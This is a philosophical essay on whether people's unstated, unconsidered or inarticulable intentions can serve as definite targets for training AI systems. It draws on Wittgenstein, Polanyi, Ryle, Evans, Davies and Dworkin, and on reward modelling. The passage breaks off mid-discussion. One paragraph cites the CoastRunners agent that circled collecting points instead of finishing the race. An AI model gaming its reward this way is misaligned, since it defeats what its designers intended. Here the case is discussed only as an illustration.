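# Tacit human intentions as a target for AI training

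## What would make an unspoken intention a well-defined target for training?

A tacit intention is one that its holder has not fully put into words. Such intentions matter to artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems to do what people want, and people seldom say everything they want. Wittgenstein gives an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in a note printed with section 70. Someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order, but does not answer.

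The protest seems fair even if the speaker had never thought about dice. If an AI system took the games teacher's place, its developers would need to know what to train it towards, because the wording of the order allows gambling even though the speaker objects to it.

The speaker may have kept silent about dice for different reasons. He may have assumed that nobody teaches children to gamble, and would have said so at once if asked. His intention was then merely unstated, like that of a woman who sends her husband out for milk and wants the kind they always buy. Or he may never have thought about gambling in connection with children, in which case his intention on this point was unconsidered. Similarly, someone who asks a neighbour to water the garden for a fortnight has usually not considered what the neighbour should do if the council announces a hosepipe ban on the third day.

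Other intentions are inarticulable, meaning that their holder cannot say what she wants even when asked directly. A cook trying to reproduce her grandmother's soup can tell from a spoonful that it is wrong, and perhaps that it is getting closer, without being able to say what is missing. The *Philosophical Investigations* compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc, knowing how people use the word "game" and knowing how a clarinet sounds. People ordinarily know how a clarinet sounds without being able to describe the sound, and anyone who finds such knowledge odd is probably thinking of facts like the mountain's height.

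Asking a question is enough to recover an unstated intention. The owner of the garden will also answer a question about the hosepipe ban, but she may be deciding on the spot. Questioning the cook doesn't recover her intention, but handing her two bowls and asking which is closer to what she wants may recover much of it.

### Intentions, wishes, preferences and values

Philosophers use "intention" for a plan to do something later, for the purpose with which someone acts, and for the quality of acting intentionally. They disagree about how these are related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) covers theories on which intention is not a mental state. Michael Bratman's account, which treats intentions as plans, is the useful one for training targets. On his account, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and serves as a starting point for reasoning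 about means. Even a person's strongest desire need not do any of this, because she can want something more than anything else without having committed to pursuing it. Bratman adds that plans are typically partial, and that people fill them in as circumstances change. If he is right, tacit content does not make an intention defective. For example, someone can intend to have the children learn a game before dinner without having chosen the game.

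The satisfaction conditions of an intention are the outcomes or actions that would fulfill it. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, uses them to separate intentions from wishes, following the philosopher John Searle. If a man wishes for a freshly painted house, his wish is fulfilled once the house is painted, no matter who paints it or how. But only an action can satisfy an intention, and the intention must itself bring about that action in the right way. People can also intend only what they think they can accomplish. In Zaibert's example, Laura can intend to go to the movies, but she can only wish for rain tomorrow.

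Orders fit this scheme a little awkwardly, since the speaker intends something that somebody else will do. The usual solution is to rephrase "I intend that the children learn a game" as "I intend to bring it about that they learn one". On that reading, the order is the speaker's means, and whether the intention is satisfied depends partly on what the teacher does. If the children happened to learn a game from television, that would satisfy a wish that they knew one, but hardly the intention behind the order.

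The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". A person can prefer chess to draughts without intending that anyone play either. Values differ from both preferences and intentions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) defines them, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. It also sets out six things with which an AI system might align, and the last column of the table applies these to the game order.

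| Target | The agent does what ... | For the game order |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person instructs it to do | Any game, gambling with dice included |
| Expressed intentions | the person intends it to do | A game of the sort the speaker meant |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows that he prefers | A game like those he has bought before |
| Informed preferences | he would want if rational and informed | The game he would pick if he knew them all |
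| Interest or well-being | is objectively best for him | Perhaps whatever keeps the house quiet |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | A game that it is right to teach children |

Intentions come second in Gabriel's list, as the remedy for systems that take instructions too literally. Gabriel supports closing the gap between instructions and intentions but does not think this is enough for alignment. People's intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful, and a very fast system may have to act where nobody has formed an intention. He favours principles that are based on people's beliefs about value and leave room for individual direction.

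Unstated intentions belong under "expressed intentions" despite the label, because his own illustration is a system that knows not to destroy property or human life while it performs some mundane task, and hardly anybody says that aloud. Content that a person never considered is harder to place. When their plan doesn't cover a situation, a system that tries to follow it may have to draw on their preferences or values instead.

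In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that the usual definition of alignment, as acting in accordance with human intentions or values, underdetermines the problem because it leaves open which values and whose. The objection is sound, but even if developers trained on only one speaker's intentions, they would still need to know whether those intentions are definite enough to train on.

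### How developers train a model towards a target

Training a language model to do what people want often begins with demonstrations. People write good responses to sample requests, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar responses more probable. This approach is limited by the demonstrators' own skill. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that goes further. Developers capture human evaluations of a system's behaviour in a reward model, then use that model to train the system, which can thus learn tasks that people can evaluate but cannot demonstrate. The cook with her two bowls is in much the same position, so the method looks promising for intentions that people cannot put into words.

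The evaluations commonly take the form of pairwise comparisons. A rater sees two outputs, A and B, for the same request and picks the better one. The reward model is a network that assigns each output a number, r, and a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose A is a card-matching game with a reward of 1.5 and B is gambling with dice, with a reward of -0.5. The difference is 2, exp(-2) is about 0.135, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.135, or about 0.88, that the rater will pick the card game. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks the cards, the penalty is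 about 0.13. If she picks the dice, it is about 2.13, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent.

Two properties of the formula matter for tacit intentions. First, it uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never determine the absolute values. Second, when two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted probability of choosing either one is one half. That even split can arise because the rater is indifferent, because she cannot rank the outputs and picks at random when the form requires a choice, or because half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half B. The rewards are equal in all three cases, although only the indifferent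 rater regards the outputs as equally good.

Developers can also base rewards on written text. A rubric is a list of criteria against which a person or, more often, another model scores an output, and the total serves as the reward. A rubric for children's games might award three points if the players need not read, two if the rules take under five minutes to explain and two if everyone plays at once, but gambling with dice can earn all seven points. Adding "suitable for children" would probably lower its score, but by how much depends on how the grading model interprets "suitable". The rubric then relies on the grader to supply part of the intention that its author left unstated.

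A constitution, in this setting, is a longer document of principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares pairs of outputs using such principles, and its choices replace human choices in training the reward model.

### Determinacy, identifiability and stability

Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" for a designer's mistake in telling a system what to do. The instructions she actually builds in, which they call the design specification, then fall short of the ideal specification, which is what she had in mind. This description assumes that the designer intended something definite. That assumption needs checking when intentions are tacit, especially because a reward model gives every output a score, whether or not anyone's intention determines what the score should be.

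A target has determinacy if there is a fact about whether a given outcome satisfies the intention. Suppose a man in a city square points and says, "Stand roughly there". A spot one step to the left satisfies his intention and the far side of the square does not, but there may be no fact about whether a spot four metres away does. An observer might know everything about his intention, and get the same account of it however she asked, and the boundary would still be vague. So a target can pass the other two tests and fail this one. This does not make the order any worse, since, as Wittgenstein remarks about a nearly identical instruction, "inexact" does not mean "unusable".

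Gaps in a person's preferences deserve the same caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can close in only one way, because reflection would uncover a ranking the person already had, from gaps that could close in several ways, where the outcome is undetermined. Other gaps cannot close at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. A preference is determinate only in the first case, but a rater who hesitates over a form may look the same in all three.

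A target is identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, singles out one answer about what the intention is. Suppose the speaker in the story did have a definite view. His protest fits an objection to playing for money and an objection to dice equally well. We could tell which he meant from his reaction to snakes and ladders, or to a card game for pennies, but not from the protest alone. His intention would then be determinate but not identifiable. Inference from behaviour meets the same difficulty on a large scale because, as Gabriel notes, any one pattern of behaviour is optimal under many reward functions.

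Stability requires that different reasonable ways of asking or observing yield the same answer about what the person intends. An example by the philosopher George Schumm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how this can fail. A shopper is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls seem equal. For the same kind of reason, she prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. If she first chooses between boxes 1 and 2 and then compares the winner with box 3, she ends up with box 3, but if she starts with boxes 2 and 3, she ends up with box 1. No set of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce this cycle. If her three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives the boxes equal rewards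 and predicts that she is equally likely to choose either box in any pair.

When the shopper's answers shift, there seems to be no such thing as the box she wants, so her intention lacks determinacy as well as stability. But answers can also shift while the fact stays the same. The cook might say over the telephone that her soup needs salt, then taste it at the stove and find that it needs lemon. There was a fact about which soup would satisfy her, and tasting revealed it. Anyone who treats her telephone answer as equally good evidence has an unstable target, and can make it identifiable only by assuming instead that tasting is more reliable.

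People's answers may be stable and still not determine what they intend. If the longer response in every sample is also the more thorough one, ratings, comparisons and demonstrations may agree perfectly without showing whether people want length or thoroughness.

How much of each property a target needs depends on its use. In Wittgenstein's example, a joiner does not want the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch. A human teacher can likewise manage with a rough idea of what counts as a suitable game, because she will mostly choose among familiar ones. Reinforcement learning is more demanding because it searches for whatever scores highest. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The intention was definite enough, since everyone wanted the boat to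 finish, and the fault was in the score used to represent it. But the search led to a way of playing far from the one the designers had in mind, and a tacit intention is most likely to be blurred or hard to read in such cases.

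## Can knowledge that nobody can state have definite content?

The cook who cannot say what her soup is missing clearly knows something about how it should taste, but it is less clear whether her knowledge has definite content. If she could not state it after careful thought, and nobody else could either, one might suspect that there is no fact about what she knows.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known examples of tacit knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist knows how to keep her balance, but she may have no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, how she does it. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then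 the composite was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and identified the man only after watching a film of him walking about.

Polanyi explains these cases by how attention works. We attend to a whole by relying on its parts, and we cannot rely on a part and attend to it at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. The cyclist relies on her muscular movements to attend to riding, so she cannot report them. If this explanation is correct, we can infer from her silence where her attention is, but not whether her movements follow a definite pattern. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements, but argues that she knew how to make them before anyone had identified them.

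In one experiment he cites, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked to identify them. The experimenters had the correct list. So a person can misreport what they know even when it has exact content that somebody else can write down.

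Polanyi also makes the stronger claim that all understanding is tacit. However much a teacher writes down, the pupil still has to make sense of it, and no further instruction can do that for him.

### Ryle's regress and a reply

Gilbert Ryle (1945) had already argued for something close to this in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He rejects the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some proposition, such as a rule for doing it well. People can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, since they may think of the wrong rule or fail to see how it applies. If the doctrine were true, a person would have to consider a second rule before they could consider the first intelligently, and a third before the second, so no intelligent act could ever begin.

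In one of Ryle's examples, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them correctly, but still plays badly. In another, which Ryle takes from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. His teacher adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows.

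The argument applies to written training targets. A developer can lengthen a rubric indefinitely, but whoever scores outputs with it must know how to apply it, and at some point that knowledge cannot be another line in the rubric. The knowledge may still be definite. Ryle thought that principles or standards govern a skilled performance, and that one can always, in principle, explain why the performer tends to succeed. He objected only to the idea that she must know these principles "implicitly", as a set of truths she never states.

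Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of that idea in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that "all knowing-how is knowing-that". On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. She thinks of it practically, as something to do, so reading a description of it would not give her the same knowledge. Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by denying that people must consider a proposition to use their knowledge of it. A man leaving a room turns the doorknob because he knows that this opens the door, and he need not stop to consider the fact. If "considering" means something that automatic, he could not do it stupidly, and the regress does not start.

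The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* responds that Ryle was discussing people considering recipes and other instructions as a guide to action, so an appeal to unspoken mental states begs the question against him. That seems right as a reading of Ryle, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. The two views differ little about the cook, and neither makes her knowledge vague. Stanley and Williamson would credit her with knowing that *this* is how the soup should taste, a truth she can express only with the bowl in front of her, while Ryle would credit her with an ability, exercised in tasting, that meets certain standards.

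### Who could write it down, and for whom

Whether someone can put knowledge into words depends on the writer and the reader. The sociologist Harry Collins builds on this in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Tacit knowledge is relational when it goes unsaid for social reasons, such as people keeping secrets or not realising what a newcomer lacks. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists trying to copy a new type of laser and found that nobody got one working from published papers alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one. The builders could in principle have written down everything a reader with similar training needed, if they had known what to include. In the same way, a person could in principle state an unstated intention if they knew what to include.

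Somatic tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Balancing a bicycle is Collins's example as well as Polanyi's, and the physics is not especially hard. To stay up while leaning at an angle θ, a rider moving at speed v must follow a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed it is about 117 metres. The cyclist cannot write this down, and if a physicist wrote it for her she could not work it out in time to stay upright. An engineer can nevertheless build the calculation into a machine that rides. The content is as definite as anyone could wish, but the rider is neither its writer nor its natural reader.

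In some intermediate cases, a record fixes the content of the knowledge, but a student still has to learn to see it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi imagines a map of the human body made of a thousand thin slices. He concedes that the slices would fully determine where every organ lies, but denies that someone who knew only the slices would know the arrangement as a surgeon does.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic must know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which varies from city to city and changes over time. Collins thought that people acquire such knowledge only by living among those who have it, and that nobody knows how to write it out in full for an outsider or a machine. A local could write a useful guide for someone who already knew how traffic works in a similar city. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components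 of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that written criteria miss more of a shared preference when more people take part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea.

Of the three kinds of tacit knowledge, collective knowledge gives the most reason to doubt that its content is definite. If local drivers disagree about what a glance means, or the custom is changing, there may be no fact about its meaning. But the doubt then comes from the disagreement or change, not from being unable to state the custom, since a society could have a settled custom that none of its members could describe.

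### Two rule systems for the same sentences

Grammar offers a stricter test, because speakers often have clear judgments about sentences but cannot state the rules behind them. Most English speakers will shorten "Kim is happy" to "Kim's happy" but will not shorten the last word of "Kim is happier than Tim is", and hardly any could say why. Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the rules of their language tacitly, and that linguists should find the rules speakers actually have in mind.

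Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what could make one set of rules the right one. He imagined two grammars of English that generate the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what every boy says, meaning they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it and can state its rules. Native speakers of English learned neither grammar. On Chomsky's view, one of the two may still be theirs, and Quine wanted to know what evidence would favour it over the other.

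Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Quine argues that asking native speakers which division is right does not help, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. Their judgments about which sentences are English do not help either, because the two grammars agree on all of them. Quine leaves open the possibility of an answer, suggesting that speakers might be disposed to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others, and he asks for explicit criteria.

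Gareth Evans and Martin Davies addressed this question in the 1980s. Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One theory of what these sentences mean is a list with 100 entries. Another has an entry for each of the 20 words and one rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, but a speaker who had stored the list would differ in other ways from one who had stored the word entries and the rule.

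| What happens to the speaker | If she stores the list | If she stores words and a combining rule |
|---|---|---|
| She loses one entry | She loses one sentence and keeps 99 | She loses the ten sentences containing a word, or all 100 if the combining rule goes |
| She learns an eleventh name from one sentence | She understands that sentence only | She understands ten new sentences |
| She discovers that "John" names someone else | She must correct ten entries | She corrects one entry, and ten meanings change |

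If a stroke left a patient unable to understand any sentence about John but did no other damage, that would be evidence for the second arrangement. For Evans and Davies, a speaker's tacit knowledge of the word-based theory consists in having a single state that causes her to understand all ten sentences. An observer can find out whether she has such a state from the patterns in which she acquires, loses and revises her understanding.

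Davies saw that which sentences a speaker forgets could, on its own, be misleading evidence. He imagines a speaker who has memorised the list but stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two kinds of nutrient to survive. If the supply to one row fails, she forgets every sentence containing a particular name, just as if she had lost a single entry for that name. But her memory holds 100 separate items, and the nutrient supply that connects them has nothing to do with what they mean. Revision is a better test, because if she learned that the name belonged to someone else, she would have to correct the cells in that row one by one.

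Revision also distinguishes theories that are more alike. A third theory has no separate combining rule and instead builds the method of combination into each of the ten predicates. If the speakers adopted a convention that every sentence now describes yesterday, someone with a separate combining rule could make one change, while someone with the third theory would need ten.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) suggests that a story like the nutrient one could be told about revision. Davies would need an account of what makes a causal process depend on information, and according to the paper, he probably does not have one. This is a real difficulty for what a pattern of revision can prove. But patterns of revision still distinguish many rule systems that verdicts on sentences alone cannot, so they at least partly meet Quine's demand for evidence.

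His puzzle is also a smaller problem for training targets than it first appears. If two rules match on every possible outcome, they give an intention the same satisfaction conditions, and a developer can train towards either. A problem arises when the rules match only on the cases someone has checked. The causal structure behind a person's verdicts then matters a lot, because it determines what she will say about the next case.

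### Whose rules are they?

A philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein may object that the rules belong to the theorist, not the speaker. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Universal Grammar*, argues that people use words much as they play tennis, without knowing the mechanics. In her view, children are not grammarians, and nobody needs principles in order to speak. She explains the case of Kim and Tim without any hidden rule. The shortened form "than Tim's" would suggest that Tim owns something, and children never hear anyone use it that way. She also cites experiments by Hudson-Kam and Newport in which children who heard inconsistent speech ignored the minor variations and reproduced the most common forms.

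These findings count against the view that children are born with grammatical principles. They are weaker evidence against Evans and Davies, who made no claim about how speakers acquire the causal structure. A child who picks up the most common pattern and extends it to new words may well have acquired the kind of common cause they describe. Moyal-Sharrock and her opponents also agree about what English speakers will and won't say, and disagree only about why. She reports that adults differ over complex sentences. In those cases, either the content is less settled or different people have different grammars.

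A narrower form of the objection is harder to answer. Evans held that tacit knowledge of grammar is not belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates his reason with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies, depending on what else she wants. A rat that has learned to avoid the soup can only avoid it. Knowledge of grammar resembles the rat's state because people use it only to understand and produce sentences. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state is not connected to reasons or concepts and so "isn't any form of knowledge".

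Thomas Nagel proposed a test by which some of these rules would count as the speaker's own knowledge. A patient in psychoanalysis may recognise a statement "from the inside" as something he believed all along, without inferring it from his own behaviour. According to Nagel, accurate statements of grammatical rules often produce the same recognition. Stephen Stich replied that most rules in linguistics are too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise in this way. The test therefore works best for simple rules, which a speaker might have worked out herself.

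Saul Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks whether any fact about a person settles which rule she means. But we can accept the objection about ownership without sharing this scepticism. If the theorist's rule correctly describes a structure that produces the speaker's verdicts, those verdicts have a definite pattern, whether or not we call the structure her knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

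Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best machine simulation of a human skill follows certain steps, people with the skill tacitly know those steps, because similar effects have similar causes. The Danish schoolboys are a counterexample, because they sound alike even though they learned different rules. For the same reason, a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly may not have learned the criteria the raters use.

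Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to a separate question, whether a model has tacit knowledge of its own. Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common causal factor must handle inputs that share a meaning, and those inputs must share some property that activates the factor. He thought that neural networks fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no identical part. Budding relaxes the condition by arguing that similar representations are enough. Language models turn words into lists of numbers that lie close together when the words have similar meanings, and she counts this closeness as the shared property.

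Closeness supports that conclusion only if the model processes nearby inputs in the same way, so the argument depends on experiments that interfere with the model. Budding uses a study by Meng and colleagues (2022) of the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the answer. Next they rewrote a small part of the network so that it placed the tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, whereas only the edited sentence should have changed if the model had memorised each sentence separately. This experiment is close to Davies's test of revision.

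Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread and others spread too far. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the first step may not locate the common cause reliably. GPT-J is also an early model, and the study dealt with facts about the world, not judgements of quality. Still, it shows how one could investigate content that isn't written in any line of a program.

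The same method could in principle reveal whether a reward model favours long answers or thorough ones when length and thoroughness always occurred together in its training data. It could not reveal which of these the raters cared about, because the common cause it found would be in the network, not in the raters.

### From judging to intending

None of these arguments gives a reason to think that knowledge lacks definite content merely because its holder cannot state it. The subjects in the shock experiment were tracking particular syllables, and the cyclist's steering follows a formula she has never seen. Where there is reason for doubt, it is because people's verdicts vary, as with a changing custom or a sentence that divides native speakers.

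Knowing how to judge is different from intending something. An intention, as Bratman describes it, controls conduct and guides reasoning about means, and the cook's palate does neither on its own. A restaurant critic might have the same palate and no wish to make soup. The cook's sister, who never liked the dish, could use the same palate to avoid serving anything that tasted like it. All three might agree about which of two bowls is closer to the grandmother's, and a reward model trained on that comparison would learn the same thing from each.

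The cook's palate can supply content for an intention that she has formed in some other way. She intends the soup to taste as her grandmother's did, and her ability to recognise that taste helps to determine which soups would satisfy her, even though she could not describe any of them. The developer then needs evidence about both what she can tell apart and what she is trying to do. If her grandmother always oversalted the soup, the cook will correctly identify the salty bowl as the authentic one, but whether she wants to serve it depends on whether she is trying to recreate a memory or to give her guests a good dinner.

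## Does an intention settle cases its holder never considered?

The man who wanted the children to learn a game had never thought about dice. But his protest, "I didn't mean that sort of game," is in the past tense, so it is a claim about what he meant when he made the request. If he were only giving a new instruction, he would say something like "Please stop, I'd rather they didn't gamble." So if his protest is true, his intention excluded dice before anyone mentioned them.

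Even if he did think of dice and has forgotten it, he would have objected just as firmly to Russian roulette or a knife fight, and nobody supposes that he considered all of these before he spoke. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who says that his broom is in the corner and is then asked whether he meant the broomstick and the brush. The man would probably answer that he had not thought specially of either, and Wittgenstein calls this the right answer. Yet a helper who was told to fetch the broom and brought only the stick would not have carried out the order.

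Wittgenstein also considers a teacher who orders a pupil to keep adding two, and who later says he already knew, when he gave the order, that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, and also lets the teacher say he meant it, as long as he does not claim to have thought about that step. The teacher's claim amounts to saying that he would have answered "1002" if someone had asked him then. Wittgenstein compares it to a man's claim that he would have jumped in to help if someone had fallen into the water, which can be true even if he had not been thinking about water. The protest about dice can be true in the same way.

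The source of the unconsidered content is sometimes easy to identify. A woman who proposes a game of chess intends to play a game in which bishops move diagonally, whether or not she thinks of bishops. According to the *Philosophical Investigations*, the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it connect her intention with the rules. The *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s, similarly asks whether someone who gives the order "Bring me a brick" must have thought of the orders it contrasts with, such as "Take these two bricks away". But unlike the rules of chess, the games fit for children are not set out in any official list, so the protest about dice needs some other support.

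### A general intention that covers the case

The speaker may have had a general intention, for example that the children should learn something suitable, and gambling may fall outside it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described such a case in The New York Review of Books in 1972. A father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he "had not and could not have thought about". If one of the children later convinces him that an act he had thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. Dworkin argues that the father appealed to the *concept* of fairness rather than laying down his own *conception* of it, meaning his theory of which acts are unfair.

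Dworkin was writing about the United States Constitution, which prohibits "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing any. He later restated the distinction as one between abstract and concrete intentions. In *Bork's Jurisprudence* (1990), he imagines telling his estate agent to get the highest price for his house but to do nothing unfair. The agent thinks bluffing is unfair and knows that her client disagrees. The client has an abstract conviction that nobody should act unfairly on his behalf and a concrete conviction that bluffing is fair. Both are genuine, and he sees no conflict between them. The agent does, so she has to choose which to follow. She cannot settle this by learning more about her client. Even if he has an opinion about how agents should treat their clients' opinions, she still needs a reason to treat that opinion as final.

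The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* has an easier example. An adviser tells a colleague to vote on tenure according to teaching and research, and the colleague knows that the adviser opposes Professor Green. The colleague then finds impressive evaluations and plenty of publications in Green's record. If the adviser had not seen the record, a vote for Green would follow the advice better than a vote against. The colleague would be correcting a factual mistake, whereas the estate agent would be replacing her client's view of fairness with her own.

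A general intention can also be broader or narrower. Dworkin supposes that the framers of the Equal Protection Clause, which guarantees everyone "equal protection of the laws", never considered racial quotas meant to repair past segregation. The clause might forbid only the kinds of discrimination they expected it to forbid. Or it might guarantee equality for black people, equality between races, or equality for all citizens. All four readings fit the same facts about what the framers thought, but they can give different verdicts on quotas.

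The order to teach a game can be read in the same way. The speaker may have wanted the children not to lose money, not to pick up a taste for betting, or not to learn anything their friends' parents would complain about. Playing dice for money goes against all three, so his intention excludes it whichever he had. Playing for matchsticks loses the children no money but may still give them a taste for betting, so whether his intention excludes it depends on which he had. An intention can settle one case even when we can't say exactly how general it is.

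Whittington, in *Dworkin's "Originalism"*, objects that abstract words do not establish an abstract intention. A man who says "the children are playing" may be talking about his dogs, and we can only find out by learning more about him. The breadth of an intention is likewise a question of historical fact. This is a good objection to reading a broad intention into the single word "game". If the speaker has often complained about the lottery but lets the children bet matchsticks at Christmas, that is evidence that he objects to betting money. But such evidence may show only that he holds several convictions he has never ranked, in which case the agent still has its original problem.

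### What the speaker took for granted

Perhaps no intention about gambling is needed, even a general one. In *Literal meaning* (1979), Searle argues that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only relative to background assumptions. Recanati discusses several of his examples in *The Limits of Expressibility* (2002). A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not encase the steak in concrete or deliver it to his house. Someone who stabs the lawn with a knife has not obeyed an order to cut the grass, and someone who runs a lawnmower over a cake has not obeyed an order to cut the cake. Searle thinks "cut" has the same literal meaning in both orders, but people assume that one cuts grass and cakes in different ways.

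The speaker may likewise have relied on the fact that people around him do not teach children to gamble. If the assumptions change, the same words can be a request for something else. Recanati mentions a situation where people slice grass into strips and sell it to customers who want a lawn in a hurry. A knife might be the right tool there. A croupier training her children for the family trade might say "Show the children a game" and be pleased if they were taught a dice game.

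The number of such assumptions is indefinite, and spelling one out brings in others. A customer who adds "on a plate, at this table" still assumes that the plate will be the right way up. In his early work, Searle held that a speaker can say whatever he can mean. Recanati argues that this principle, on its most natural reading, is incompatible with Searle's later examples, although Searle denied it. If Recanati is right, the customer could state any particular exclusion once it came up, but could not list everything his order excludes.

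Background assumptions explain the steak example better than the dice example. No waiter considers serving steak in concrete, but the games teacher did teach gambling, so he may not have shared the speaker's assumptions. If he grew up where children learn to gamble with dice at five, the speaker's intention would still exclude gambling, because the speaker relied on the customs he himself knew. But it would be harsh to blame the teacher for not guessing those customs. Background assumptions also give little guidance on activities for which the household has no settled custom.

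### The purpose of the order

An order usually serves some further purpose, and that purpose can settle cases too. Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein, made the connection between an action and its further purpose central to her book *Intention* (1957). McGinn explains in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* that, for Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In one of her examples, a man moves his arm to work a pump, and works the pump to fill a house's water tank. An observer can usually see what someone is doing, but McGinn notes that discovering their further intentions normally takes background knowledge or more questions.

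If asked why he wanted the children to learn a game, the speaker might say "To keep them busy until dinner" or "To tire them out before bed." Chess serves the first purpose but not the second, even if he has never thought about teaching them chess. Purpose can therefore distinguish between games that are equally suitable for children and equally familiar to the household.

It does not explain the protest, however, because gambling for money would keep most children busy until dinner. If the speaker's intention excludes dice, it does so because of other things he cares about, which he was not trying to promote when he gave the order. By Anscombe's test, he also did not exclude dice intentionally. She held that the question "Why?" does not apply when a person was not aware of doing the thing. If someone asked him "Why did you rule out dice?", he could only reply that he had never thought of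 them.

The purpose itself may also be unclear. The *Philosophical Investigations* says it is "not everywhere clear" what we should call the point of an order. Giving light is essential to a lamp and decorating the room is not, but the line between essential and inessential is not always sharp. The speaker may want the children to be busy and to get on better with each other. If a game achieved only one of these, he might be unable to say whether it had served its purpose.

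### What he would have said if asked

On the simplest account, an intention covers whatever its holder would have said it covered if asked when he formed it. This fits Wittgenstein's remark about the teacher and the number 1002. It is also practical, because people can often ask. Lawyers have used a version of this account, which Dworkin describes in The New York Review of Books. In that version, a vague constitutional clause covers only what the people who wrote it had in mind, or would have condemned if they had thought of it. Dworkin rejects the theory because people can be wrong about what their own instructions require, as in the example of the father.

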